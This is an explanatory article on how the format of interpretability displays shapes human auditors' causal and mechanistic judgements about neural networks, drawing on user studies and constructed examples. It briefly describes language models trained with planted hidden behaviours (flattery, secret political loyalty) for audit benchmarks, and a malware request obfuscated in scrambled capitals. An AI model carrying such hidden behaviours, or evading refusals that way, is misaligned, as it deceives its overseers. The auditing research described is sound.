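# How the format of interpretability displays affects human auditors' judgements of cause and mechanism

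## What auditors are shown and how their accuracy is measured

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its methods yield numbers, such as how strongly an internal unit responded or how much one part of an input contributed to an answer. People usually see these numbers presented as a picture, a graph, an animation, a sequence of steps or an average over many inputs, and judge from that display what caused an output and by what mechanism. The same numbers can usually be displayed in several ways, so people who build interpretability tools have to choose one. Few experiments test how that choice affects people's judgement of neural networks, so the evidence also comes from older research into how people infer causes from moving shapes, teaching animations, charts and courtroom reconstructions.

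### What an audit asks of a person

An auditor is a person who examines what a model does and why, usually to detect faults or hidden behaviour. Many audits consist of asking the model questions and reading its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that auditors who could also look inside the network would have a much better chance of finding rare but serious errors. But the review also concedes that interpretability research had so far produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice.

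Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects one, and an auditor wants to know whether the cause was a gap in the applicant's work history or the postcode. The auditor's answer is a causal judgement, a claim that changing one thing would change another. The auditor can test it with an intervention, by changing the postcode and running the model again to see whether it still rejects the application. A judgement about mechanism also describes how the postcode led to the rejection inside the network.

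Most of the displays an auditor might use for this come from language models, and understanding them requires a few facts about how such a model runs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains these facts while describing a browser tool of the same name for people without a background in machine learning. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Llama model in the paper's examples splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list at one layer and one token position is an internal state. When a layer revises the state at one position, it can use information from earlier positions but not later ones.

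After the last layer, a final step converts the state at each position in the input into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Only the prediction at the last position supplies the next token of the reply. The model then adds that token to the text and runs again to produce another. The largest Llama model that PatchLens offers has 126 layers, so it computes 1,260 internal states for a ten-token sentence before the first word of an answer appears, and no display shows them all in full.

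### The main displays

A saliency map colours parts of an input by their estimated importance to the output. The colour might cover a dog's ears in a photograph or the postcode on a job application. These estimates can be badly wrong. Sharkey and colleagues describe tests in which some methods for making saliency maps gave results that did not depend on the model at all.

Feature visualization creates a new image instead of marking up an existing input. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image strongly activates one unit of a network. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about the image classifier GoogLeNet, one such image contained two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When the program had to produce several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but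 they all shared the texture of fur. A real photograph of a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of a dog's coat also activated the unit. A viewer who saw only the original image would have had a clear but mistaken idea of what the unit does.

The logit lens is a common display for language models. It applies the model's final conversion step to the state at an intermediate layer to show the words the model would predict if it stopped there. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 and found that on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that it works poorly on several later models, and that on one version of GPT-Neo it favours certain words until the very end of the network.

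The usual display is a grid with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell shows the highest-ranked word and is shaded according to a number such as that word's probability. Lincroft and colleagues warn that cells can be misread because later layers may overwrite the word shown, and information the model relies on may never rank first in any cell.

An attribution graph is a diagram of a model's internal features, with arrows that show estimates of how much each feature contributes to the next and to the output. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to go with something recognizable, such as the word "digital". In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues gave a small language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In their graph, paths run from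 the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for each word's first letter, to the output.

To make a readable diagram, the researchers first replaced part of the network with a simplified stand-in. They then removed most of the nodes, which typically cuts their number about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph could still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so they grouped related features by hand into a few labelled boxes. In the resulting diagram, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing which positions in the text the model draws on, and their method does not explain this kind of influence. If they are right, an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the missing arrow that the word does not affect the answer.

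The animated walkthrough comes more from teaching than from auditing. AnimatedLLM, one of the programs that Lincroft and colleagues review, plays back precomputed runs to animate how a model splits text into tokens, passes information between positions and produces a reply token by token. Similar video lessons have reached millions of people, but they mostly explain how this type of model is built and show little about how it produced a particular answer.

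### Separating the format from everything else

The display format is how a result is shown, as distinct from the method that produced it. For attribution graphs, the two are handled by separate software. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), a library generates the graphs and a web page lets users explore them. Someone could write another front end that showed the same graph as a film, with the features lighting up layer by layer, without changing the method.

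A display can be static, animated or stepwise. A static display shows everything at once in one unchanging picture. In an animated display, each stage of the computation replaces the last at a pace set by the system. A stepwise display also shows one stage at a time, but the viewer moves it forward and back. The logit lens, for example, could show its whole grid on a page, one column per second, or one column per button press.

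Displays also differ in how many cases they cover. The graph for "DAG" describes one run on one text, while an aggregate display pools many inputs, positions or components into one summary. Ameisen and colleagues also tried an aggregate approach, using weights meant to describe how features interact across all inputs. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, partly because the weights also linked features that are never active together. More of the connections made sense once the researchers accounted for how strongly features were active together over many texts.

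Sharkey and colleagues cite work on circuits, the parts of a network that researchers single out as responsible for a task. A circuit could closely match the network's average performance over a dataset and still be a poor guide to any single input. This matters for the auditor with the rejected job application, whose question is about a single input. For a question about how the model treats postcodes in general, one graph for one applicant would be just as poor a guide.

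Interactivity is different from animation, though the two are easy to confuse. The PatchLens grid is static, but users can click on any cell, type in a new sentence or change an internal state. Learners don't run anything in AnimatedLLM, even though its display moves. A stepwise display lets users control the pace but may not let them control anything else. If an experiment finds that a clickable animation works better than a printed diagram, the cause could be the motion, the clicking or the extra time people spend with something they can click on.

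The displays may also differ in the facts they show. Two displays have informational equivalence when they contain the same facts and differ only in format. An animation that runs through all twelve layers of a network is not equivalent in this sense to a still picture of the first and last layers. If people learn more from the animation, the ten extra layers are enough to explain why. A fair comparison would be between the animation and a page showing all twelve layers side by side. These two displays would still not be equally easy to use, since a fact can be present but hard to find. A test of format is meant to detect this difference in ease of use.

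In practice, it is hard to change a display's format while keeping its content the same. Lincroft and colleagues, who ran a user study of PatchLens, found no existing tool with matching content to compare it with. Aggregate displays always pose this problem because an average discards the differences between the cases it pools. Showing people an average in one condition and the separate cases in another therefore changes the information as well as the format.

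### Readouts and interventions

A readout measures a network's internal state without changing the computation. The logit lens and the probe are both readouts. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept, such as the applicant's sex, from the network's internal states. It can detect the concept even from states that have no effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues write that such tools find correlations, and that a correlation is at best a reason to look for a cause.

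An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state or an input, made to see whether the output changes. A knockout is an intervention that sets a component's activity to zero. Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one the model had on a different input. The worked example in *PatchLens* shows how much more patching can establish than a readout, and what the limits of patching are.

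The example uses two texts that differ only in the landmark they name. On "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model predicts "Paris". On "The Colosseum is in the city of", it predicts "Rome". The user runs both and looks at the logit lens grid for the Eiffel Tower sentence. In the row of states for the word "Tower", at layer 20, the top-ranked word is "France", with "Paris" third. This readout makes it plausible that the model has identified the tower's location by layer 20, but it doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on that state.

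The user then drags the cell onto the Colosseum grid, at the same layer, over the last token of "Colosseum". The model runs the Colosseum sentence again with that one state swapped in, and the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The input text still names the Colosseum, so the swapped state must have been enough to change the answer in this setting. The readout alone could not have shown this, and someone who took its top-ranked word at face value might have expected the answer "France".

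Lincroft and colleagues point out that a single patch does not prove that the information sits only at that layer and position, or that the same place would matter for another pair of landmarks. To learn that, researchers repeat the patch over many layers, positions and pairs of texts, and usually plot the results as lines, an aggregate display. Patching also cannot reveal the effects of whatever the two texts have in common. Both sentences call for a city, so swapping states between them does not show how the model came to give a city rather than another kind of answer.

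An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The information may be elsewhere in the network, the user may have chosen a poor pair of sentences, or the tool may be broken. A newcomer to the technique cannot easily tell which explanation is correct.

Researchers also use interventions to check displays that already look causal. The arrows in an attribution graph are estimates from a simplified stand-in for the real network, and Ameisen and colleagues treat a finished graph as a hypothesis about that network. One of their graphs describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. It has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its rough size. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had kept the tens digit and worked out the last digit by adding 9 to 9. By the same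 logic, suppressing the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The tests supported the graph's broad structure but only partly supported this explanation of the digits.

Adding animation or arrows to a readout does not make it an intervention. A logit lens animated layer by layer, so that "France" gives way to "Paris", contains the same measurements as the static grid and supports the same conclusions, though it may look as if one state causes the next. A plain table, meanwhile, can report the result of an intervention. Experiments are needed to determine how well people distinguish readouts from interventions when a display encourages them to confuse the two.

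### What counts as a better display

Studies of displays measure at least four kinds of outcome, and a display can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy about causes is the share of judgements in which the viewer correctly names the part of the input or network that, if changed, would have changed the output. Prediction is how well viewers can say what the model will do with a new input. Confidence is how sure viewers are of their answers, or how well they think they understand. Liking covers ratings of enjoyment, usefulness and ease.

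A person can correctly predict what a network will do while being wrong about the cause. Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless come close to treating prediction as a substitute for causal accuracy. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, and the usual test of an explanation is whether its predictions come true. Their review mentions image models that recognize certain fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who believed that such a model relied on the shape of the fish would still predict its answers well on fishing photographs. Only a picture of a fish in open water, or of fingers without a fish, would reveal the mistake. A prediction test therefore measures knowledge of causes only if its new inputs separate the true cause from the features that usually accompany it.

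Viewers' confidence and liking are easy to record, but on their own they don't show whether a viewer is right. Confidence is more useful when recorded alongside accuracy, because an auditor who is confidently wrong is more likely to stop looking than one who is wrong but hesitant. Lincroft and colleagues reported test scores, self-rated understanding, mental demand and engagement separately for similar reasons. Their test covered how language models work in general rather than what caused a particular output.

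To mark a causal judgement right or wrong, the experimenter has to know the answer, and for most behaviour of large networks nobody does. The usual remedy is planted ground truth, which means deliberately putting a known fault or mechanism into the test material. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, so that they know the mechanism exactly, or they can train a fault in. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, although an AI agent investigated them, not a person.

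The success rate on planted faults depends partly on how the experimenter planted them. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Faults that arise by accident may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

### Sensitivity and the share of faulty cases

The percentage of correct answers, the obvious measure of auditors' accuracy, can rank two displays in the wrong order.

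Suppose that auditors see a series of models, some faulty and some sound, and say of each whether it is faulty. Their hit rate is the share of faulty models that they call faulty. Their false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that they call faulty. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 90% gives 1.28 and 40% gives −0.25. The formula assumes that an auditor feels some degree of suspicion about every model and says "faulty" whenever that suspicion passes a certain threshold. It also assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for sound models and another of the same width, centred higher, for faulty models. The distance between the centres of the two curves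 is d′. Auditors who differ in how readily they say "faulty" have different thresholds, but they have the same d′ if they tell faulty models from sound ones equally well. A d′ of zero means the auditor cannot tell them apart.

In a hypothetical comparison, auditors using Display 1 catch 90% of the faulty models and wrongly flag 40% of the sound ones, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53. With Display 2, they catch 75% and wrongly flag 15%, so d′ is 0.67 + 1.04, or about 1.71. Display 2 better helps auditors distinguish faulty models from sound ones, but the percentage of correct judgements also depends on the proportion of faulty models in the test.

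| Share of test models that are faulty | Correct with Display 1 | Correct with Display 2 | Correct if the auditor calls every model faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 84% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 87% | 76% | 90% |

In the bottom row, Display 1 looks better by 11 percentage points. Auditors using it score 81 points on the faulty models (90% of 90) and 6 on the sound ones (60% of 10), against 67.5 and 8.5 for those using Display 2. Because nearly every model in this row is faulty, the score depends mostly on how readily auditors say "faulty". As the last column shows, an auditor who called every model faulty without looking at a display would beat both groups.

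Display 1's miss rate of only 10% is not a reason to prefer it, even if a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm. The miss rate depends on where auditors set their threshold for calling a model faulty, and they can move it. If users of Display 2 became suspicious enough that they also accused 40% of the sound models, the same bell curves imply that they would catch about 93% of the faulty ones.

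The gap between 1.53 and 1.71 is small, and a real experiment would need a great many judgements to establish it. The experiment would also need to include models without faults. If every model auditors see has a fault, researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate or d′, and a display that merely makes people suspicious will score highly.

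## One small computation shown in four formats

This example uses a constructed network, so the exact cause of its output is known. An input cue, X, is either present (1) or absent (0). When X is 1, it drives component A, in an early layer, to 0.9 and component B, in a later layer, to 0.6. The output is 2B, or 1.2. A is active earlier and more strongly than B, but it has no effect on the output because nothing later in the network uses it. When X is 0, A, B and the output are all 0.

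| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Knock out A, X = 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Knock out B, X = 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 50 runs with X = 1 and 50 with X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An auditor who sees only the ordinary run can't tell which component matters, because the output is both twice B and four-thirds of A. That row is ambiguous in any format, but the two knockouts settle the question.

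If the display shows activity as brightness, A will look like the more important component. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well activity indicates importance in a real model. For 20 texts, they knocked out every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The best predictor of this change was a feature's total influence along all the paths in the attribution graph, followed by the strength of its direct arrow to the output, and then its activity.

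### What each format suggests

What a viewer learns from a static graph depends on what its arrows mean. Many network diagrams join each layer to the next. Drawn that way, the example is a chain from X to A to B to the output, and A seems to start the process. In an attribution graph, an arrow's strength is the activity at its source multiplied by the weight connecting the source to the target. In the example, the arrow from X to B has a strength of 0.6, the one from B to the output has a strength of 1.2, and no arrow leaves A. A viewer of this graph would correctly conclude that knocking out A changes nothing.

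In an animation, A lights up, then B, then the output. The order is accurate, because A is in an earlier layer. But a viewer could easily mistake the sequence for a signal passing from A to B, much as people tend to see a push when one shape touches another and the second then moves (the launching effect). A still picture with labelled layers shows the same order. If viewers of the animation believed that A passes a signal to B more often than viewers of the picture did, the animation would have caused the additional errors.

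The animation could also show arrows, including one from X to B that bypasses A. Without arrows, it would not contain the same information as the attribution graph.

A stepwise view removes the time pressure, because the viewer can go back from B to A as often as they like. But going back shows the same 0.9 each time, not what B would have been without A. If each step replaces the last on the screen, the viewer also has to remember one value while looking at the other.

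The 100 averaged inputs contain only two distinct cases, so the average is weaker evidence than it looks. A and B rise and fall together across those cases, and each correlates perfectly with the output. A chart that ranked components by how much they respond to the cue would put A first, and people are prone to read causes into averaged charts that show only correlations. More inputs of the same kind would not help. The auditor needs either inputs on which A and B behave differently or a knockout.

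### A backup component and the word "cause"

Suppose the network also has a component D, which comes after B and makes up for any shortfall in it. D equals 0.6X − B, and the output is now 2(B + D).

| Run with X = 1 | B | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Knock out B | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Knock out D | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Knock out B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knocking out B or setting it to any other value now leaves the output unchanged, because 2(B + 0.6X − B) is always 1.2X. If a causal judgement is a claim that changing one thing would change another, then B did not cause the output. Yet in the ordinary run B carried the entire signal and D carried none of it. A hospital with a standby generator is similar, because its lights stay on when the mains supply is cut, even though the mains was powering them until then.

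The disagreement disappears once the auditor specifies whether the rest of the network can respond when B is removed. Removing B reduces the output to 0 if D is held at its ordinary value of 0, but has no effect if D can respond. Someone explaining this output needs the first result, while someone trying to stop the behaviour needs the second, because disabling B alone would not stop it.

No display of the ordinary run would warn the auditor about D, because D never lights up in the animation, its average over the 100 inputs is 0, and attribution graphs show only active features by default. The auditor would therefore wrongly predict that knocking out B gives 0. Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case in which inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model invents an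 answer, an auditor has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

A chart of single knockouts would show no effect for A, B or D, which would wrongly suggest that nothing inside the network produced the output. To correct this, the chart would need a bar for knocking out B and D together.

### Self-repair in language models

Real language models behave somewhat like the network with D. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and each contains several units called heads.

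The best-documented case is GPT-2-small completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, known as name movers, help the model choose "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

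In the constructed network, an auditor could still find D by inspecting the weights, because D connects to the output as strongly as B does. Gong and colleagues prove that even this inspection can fail. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, the same effect when knocked out alone, and the same influence on the output when changed slightly. To address this, they measure each head's knockout effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, and look for heads whose effect is larger after the removal.

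This method ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head about 94% of the time. Ranking heads by ordinary single knockouts did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the heads they had found at their ordinary values, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. This intervention is equivalent to removing B while keeping D at 0. The method requires the analyst to know already which primary components to remove.

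A knockout can have a small effect even when no backup has taken over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which one component adds x to the score of the correct word and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one such subtracting head, found a similar mechanism in the name-completion circuit and attributed 39% of the self-repair there to two heads of this kind, which work differently from the backups.

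Some self-repair may be a side effect of the knockout. A language model rescales its internal state before the final step. Removing a component usually shrinks the state, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. They suggest avoiding knockouts that set a component to zero, since these can push the network into states that no real input would produce.

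Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits the damage to audits. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3, but the knockout still shows an effect. Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can usually still identify the most important components, because these matter so much more than the rest. They leave open whether a component should count as important if it makes a large direct contribution but the rest of the network fully compensates for its removal. The answer depends on what the auditor means by a cause, so better graphics could not provide it.

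### Averages over different routes

An average can also suggest a mechanism that the network never uses. In a third constructed network, the output is 2(B + C). B is 0.6 and C is 0 on half of the inputs, and the values are swapped on the other half. The output is always 1.2, and both components average 0.3. An aggregate display would show B and C each supplying half of the output, although only one of them contributes on any given input.

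Suppose that B responds to an applicant's postcode and C to a gap in their work history. An auditor who relied on the average would blame each factor for half of a given rejection, when only one of them caused it. Averaging the knockout results wouldn't correct the mistake, because knocking out B lowers the average output from 1.2 to 0.6, which again looks like a half share. In the separate results, the output falls to 0 for half of the applicants and stays at 1.2 for the others. The averaging causes the error, so a chart with one dot per applicant would remove it.

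Rushing and Nanda found a milder version of this problem with self-repair. The compensation for removing some heads seemed steady and partial when averaged over many words of text. On individual words, it ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed, so the model sometimes did better without the head.

A display can also pool too narrow a set of inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) listed the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, an earlier Google language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. Those from a collection of novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list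 suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but these meanings contradicted one another.

To see how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were selected at random or based on BERT's activity. Both readers found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets based on single neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. But they also found one in 27 of 33 sets based on arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern was therefore poor evidence that a particular neuron stood for anything. The neurons averaged about 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

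Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets occupying separate regions of BERT's internal space, and partly to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. The ten most extreme sentences from any one dataset are therefore likely to resemble one another. Showing them one at a time or in an animation would not remove the illusion. The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

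Other researchers have applied the term "interpretability illusion" to interventions that patch only part of an internal state. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this usage in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that it would also classify intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions.

Combining inputs can correct a misreading as well as cause one. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, examined a feature that was active on "is" in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". From that sentence alone, it looked like a detector for "is". Over five more sentences, it was also active on "the" and "as", typically just before "capital", so they concluded that it prompts the model to produce "capital". They could see the common pattern because they kept the sentences separate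 while comparing them.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Some errors in an attribution graph arise before anyone decides how to draw it. The method treats attention patterns as fixed, so the graph omits any influence that works by changing which positions the model attends to. The word "National" may have this kind of influence in the "DAG" example.

Ameisen and colleagues say that keeping attention fixed made some of their graphs "essentially useless". They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to the text of option B, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers also kept attention fixed in their perturbation experiments, so those tests could not have revealed an effect that ran through attention.

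*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since presented a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs, but it is not yet standard in every tool. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) still lists fixed attention as a limitation of its open-source library.

The graphs also contain error nodes, which represent activity that the simplified replacement for the network fails to reproduce. These nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace them back to the request. Animating such a graph would not supply the missing explanation.

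Pruning and grouping are different because researchers do them to make the graph readable. For another invented acronym, the default pruning settings left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. Completeness measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from nodes that the graph explains. A looser setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. Researchers have to choose between these two graphs for a static page, but an interactive display could start with the 55 nodes and show the others on request.

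Grouping can make a component look like a cause when it isn't one. In the first constructed network, A and B both respond to X, so a researcher might put them in a single box labelled "X present". Knocking out the whole box reduces the output to 0, which seems to confirm that both matter, even though A has no effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues usually tested whole groups in this way, and they acknowledge that their grouping is somewhat subjective.

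Birardi and Paulo show how much two groupings of one graph can differ. For the Dallas sentence, their automatic method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while a diagram labelled by hand used 21 features in five groups. They then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the Texas features from the automatic diagram and for 38 with those from the handmade one. An auditor could not have used that test to decide which diagram better described the mechanism.

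## Experiments with static displays of a model's internals

The experiments that come closest to testing an auditor's causal judgements mostly used image classifiers and still pictures. None used the logit lens grids or attribution graphs that auditors of language models see. Only some asked participants to work out what a change would do, while others asked them to recognize what an image showed, guess the model's next answer, or rate the display.

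### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the common argument that a synthetic image is supposed to isolate what activates a unit. Photographs that strongly activate the unit can mislead. For example, a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, so viewers can't tell which of the two matters. If the synthetic image does isolate the part that matters, people who have seen it should be better at predicting how covering part of a photograph changes the activation.

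In each trial, participants saw nine reference images for one unit of the classifier GoogLeNet. Beside these, they saw a photograph that strongly activated the unit, with two copies of it below. One copy had a square patch where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other had a patch where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. The instructions described this as choosing the image a machine would favour, so participants didn't need to know what a unit was.

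Suppose the photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and one copy has a patch over the dog's head while the other has a patch over its tail. Someone who has concluded from the reference images that the unit responds to dogs' heads will choose the copy with the head visible. This choice is a causal judgement in the sense used so far, because it predicts the result of an intervention.

Each participant saw only one kind of reference image. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

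| Reference images | What participants saw | Accuracy of crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the photograph and its two copies | 60% |
| Synthetic | Nine feature visualizations of the unit | 67% |
| Natural | Nine photographs that strongly activate the unit | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Five photographs and four feature visualizations | 66–67% |
| Blurred | Photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch | 66–67% |

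The project involved 323 crowdworkers, two experts and more than 12,000 trials. The main comparison used 7,350 of these trials, from the experts and 50 crowdworkers in each condition. Participants did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. The experts were two of the researchers who had designed the task, yet they scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

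If people don't favour one side, d′ in a choice between two options is √2 times z(share correct), so accuracy of 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, and 67% to about 0.62. The reference images helped, but participants who had them were still poor at telling the two copies apart.

Much of that performance didn't require any knowledge of the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would score 63%. Always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer area also scored 63%. The reference images therefore added only about four points to what a simple rule could achieve.

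The same group had previously asked people which of two different photographs would activate a unit more, and natural reference images helped more than synthetic ones. Zimmermann and colleagues replicated that result with crowdworkers. Photographs lost their advantage only when the question was about covering part of an image. One possible reason is that people could do the earlier task by judging general resemblance. A person can match a new dog photograph to nine others without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes or the whole face. If that is the reason, a display that helps people predict activations isn't necessarily better for identifying their cause.

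Participants' accuracy also varied widely between units, which the averages do not show. They did very well on a few, close to chance on many and clearly below chance on one. They tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation. The patches all had the same size and shape, so they could not exactly cover the part of the image that mattered. The experiment concerned only what activates a unit. An auditor would also need to know whether the unit affects the model's output, which feature visualization does not show.

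### Newer synthetic images

The 2021 result applies to one method of making synthetic images and one fairly old network. On deeper networks, that method often fills the image with fine repetitive patterns. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a replacement called MACO. It treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs, and adjusts only how the waves line up. The images therefore have about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs.

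Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for a similar occlusion task and analysed the answers of 174. Their units came from the output layers of three networks, so each one stood for a whole class, such as "peacock" or "hot dog". This made the task much easier. In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time. One of the patches often covered only background, so they could guess that covering the object mattered more. For the main experiment, the researchers moved the patch with the smaller effect onto another object or another part of the same object.

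With this harder version, MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no images. MACO images without the mask that hides unimportant areas multiplied the odds by about 2.5. Someone who would score 60% without images would score about 75% with the masked images and 79% with the unmasked ones. The older synthetic images gave no significant advantage over no images. Participants also found a vision transformer, the most modern of the three network designs, harder to predict than the other two.

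This is better evidence for synthetic images than the 2021 experiment provided, but it lacks that experiment's most important comparison, which was with photographs. Without a group that saw photographs, the results can't show whether MACO images are more useful than ordinary examples. Fel and colleagues also excluded 17 people who had performed significantly below chance. That is a sensible way to remove people who misunderstood the instructions, but it could also remove those whom a display had consistently misled.

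Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, went further in making synthetic images look natural. Their method adjusts an image until it produces a similar spread of activity inside the network to a set of real photographs. In their main study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a given word and how well images for inner neurons matched real image patches, and wrote their own labels for images. VITAL did best on all three tasks. These tasks measure recognition, and a person can recognize a zebra in a picture without knowing which part of the picture activates the neuron. The second task also favoured VITAL because the method uses strongly activating patches as the reference for its inner-neuron images.

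A separate study with 42 people used the occlusion task. For inner neurons of the network ResNet50, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older method. For neurons that represented whole classes, they were right 100%, 93% and 90% of the time. If each person answered once per method, the seven-point gap between VITAL and MACO on class neurons amounts to three people.

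Görgün and colleagues report no group without reference images, so the high scores are hard to interpret. The 83% in the MACO pilot shows how much of such a score can come from the photograph alone. Some of the difference between methods may be real, but the study doesn't show how much any of the images helped participants beyond common sense.

### Placebo explanations

A group that sees no explanation isn't always a sufficient control, because people who receive a chart may do better by paying more attention or spending longer on a problem, even if the chart is uninformative. A placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but contains no relevant information about the model or the case, can control for this.

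In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 crowdworkers to compare models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. In each trial, participants saw bar charts of how important features such as the number of bedrooms were to two models, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. They then tested both on New York listings, so they knew that the first was more accurate.

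One group saw bars from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input features. Two others saw the weights of simple linear models (ridge and lasso). The placebo group saw random numbers. All four groups saw the same chart design, so participants couldn't tell from its appearance which kind they had. Half of the experiment used 19 numerical features, and the other half added eight more, mostly categories that don't apply to most listings.

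| Source of the bars | Correct overall | With 19 features | With extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Random numbers (placebo) | 54.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 55.1% | 46.7% |

With the extra features, the SHAP group's score of 69.5% was well above the 50% expected from guessing, but only about nine points above the placebo group's. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants with no other information chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions told them not to. That strategy would have been right on five of the ten listings in the first half of the experiment and six of the ten in the second, close to the placebo group's scores. They did not test this explanation separately.

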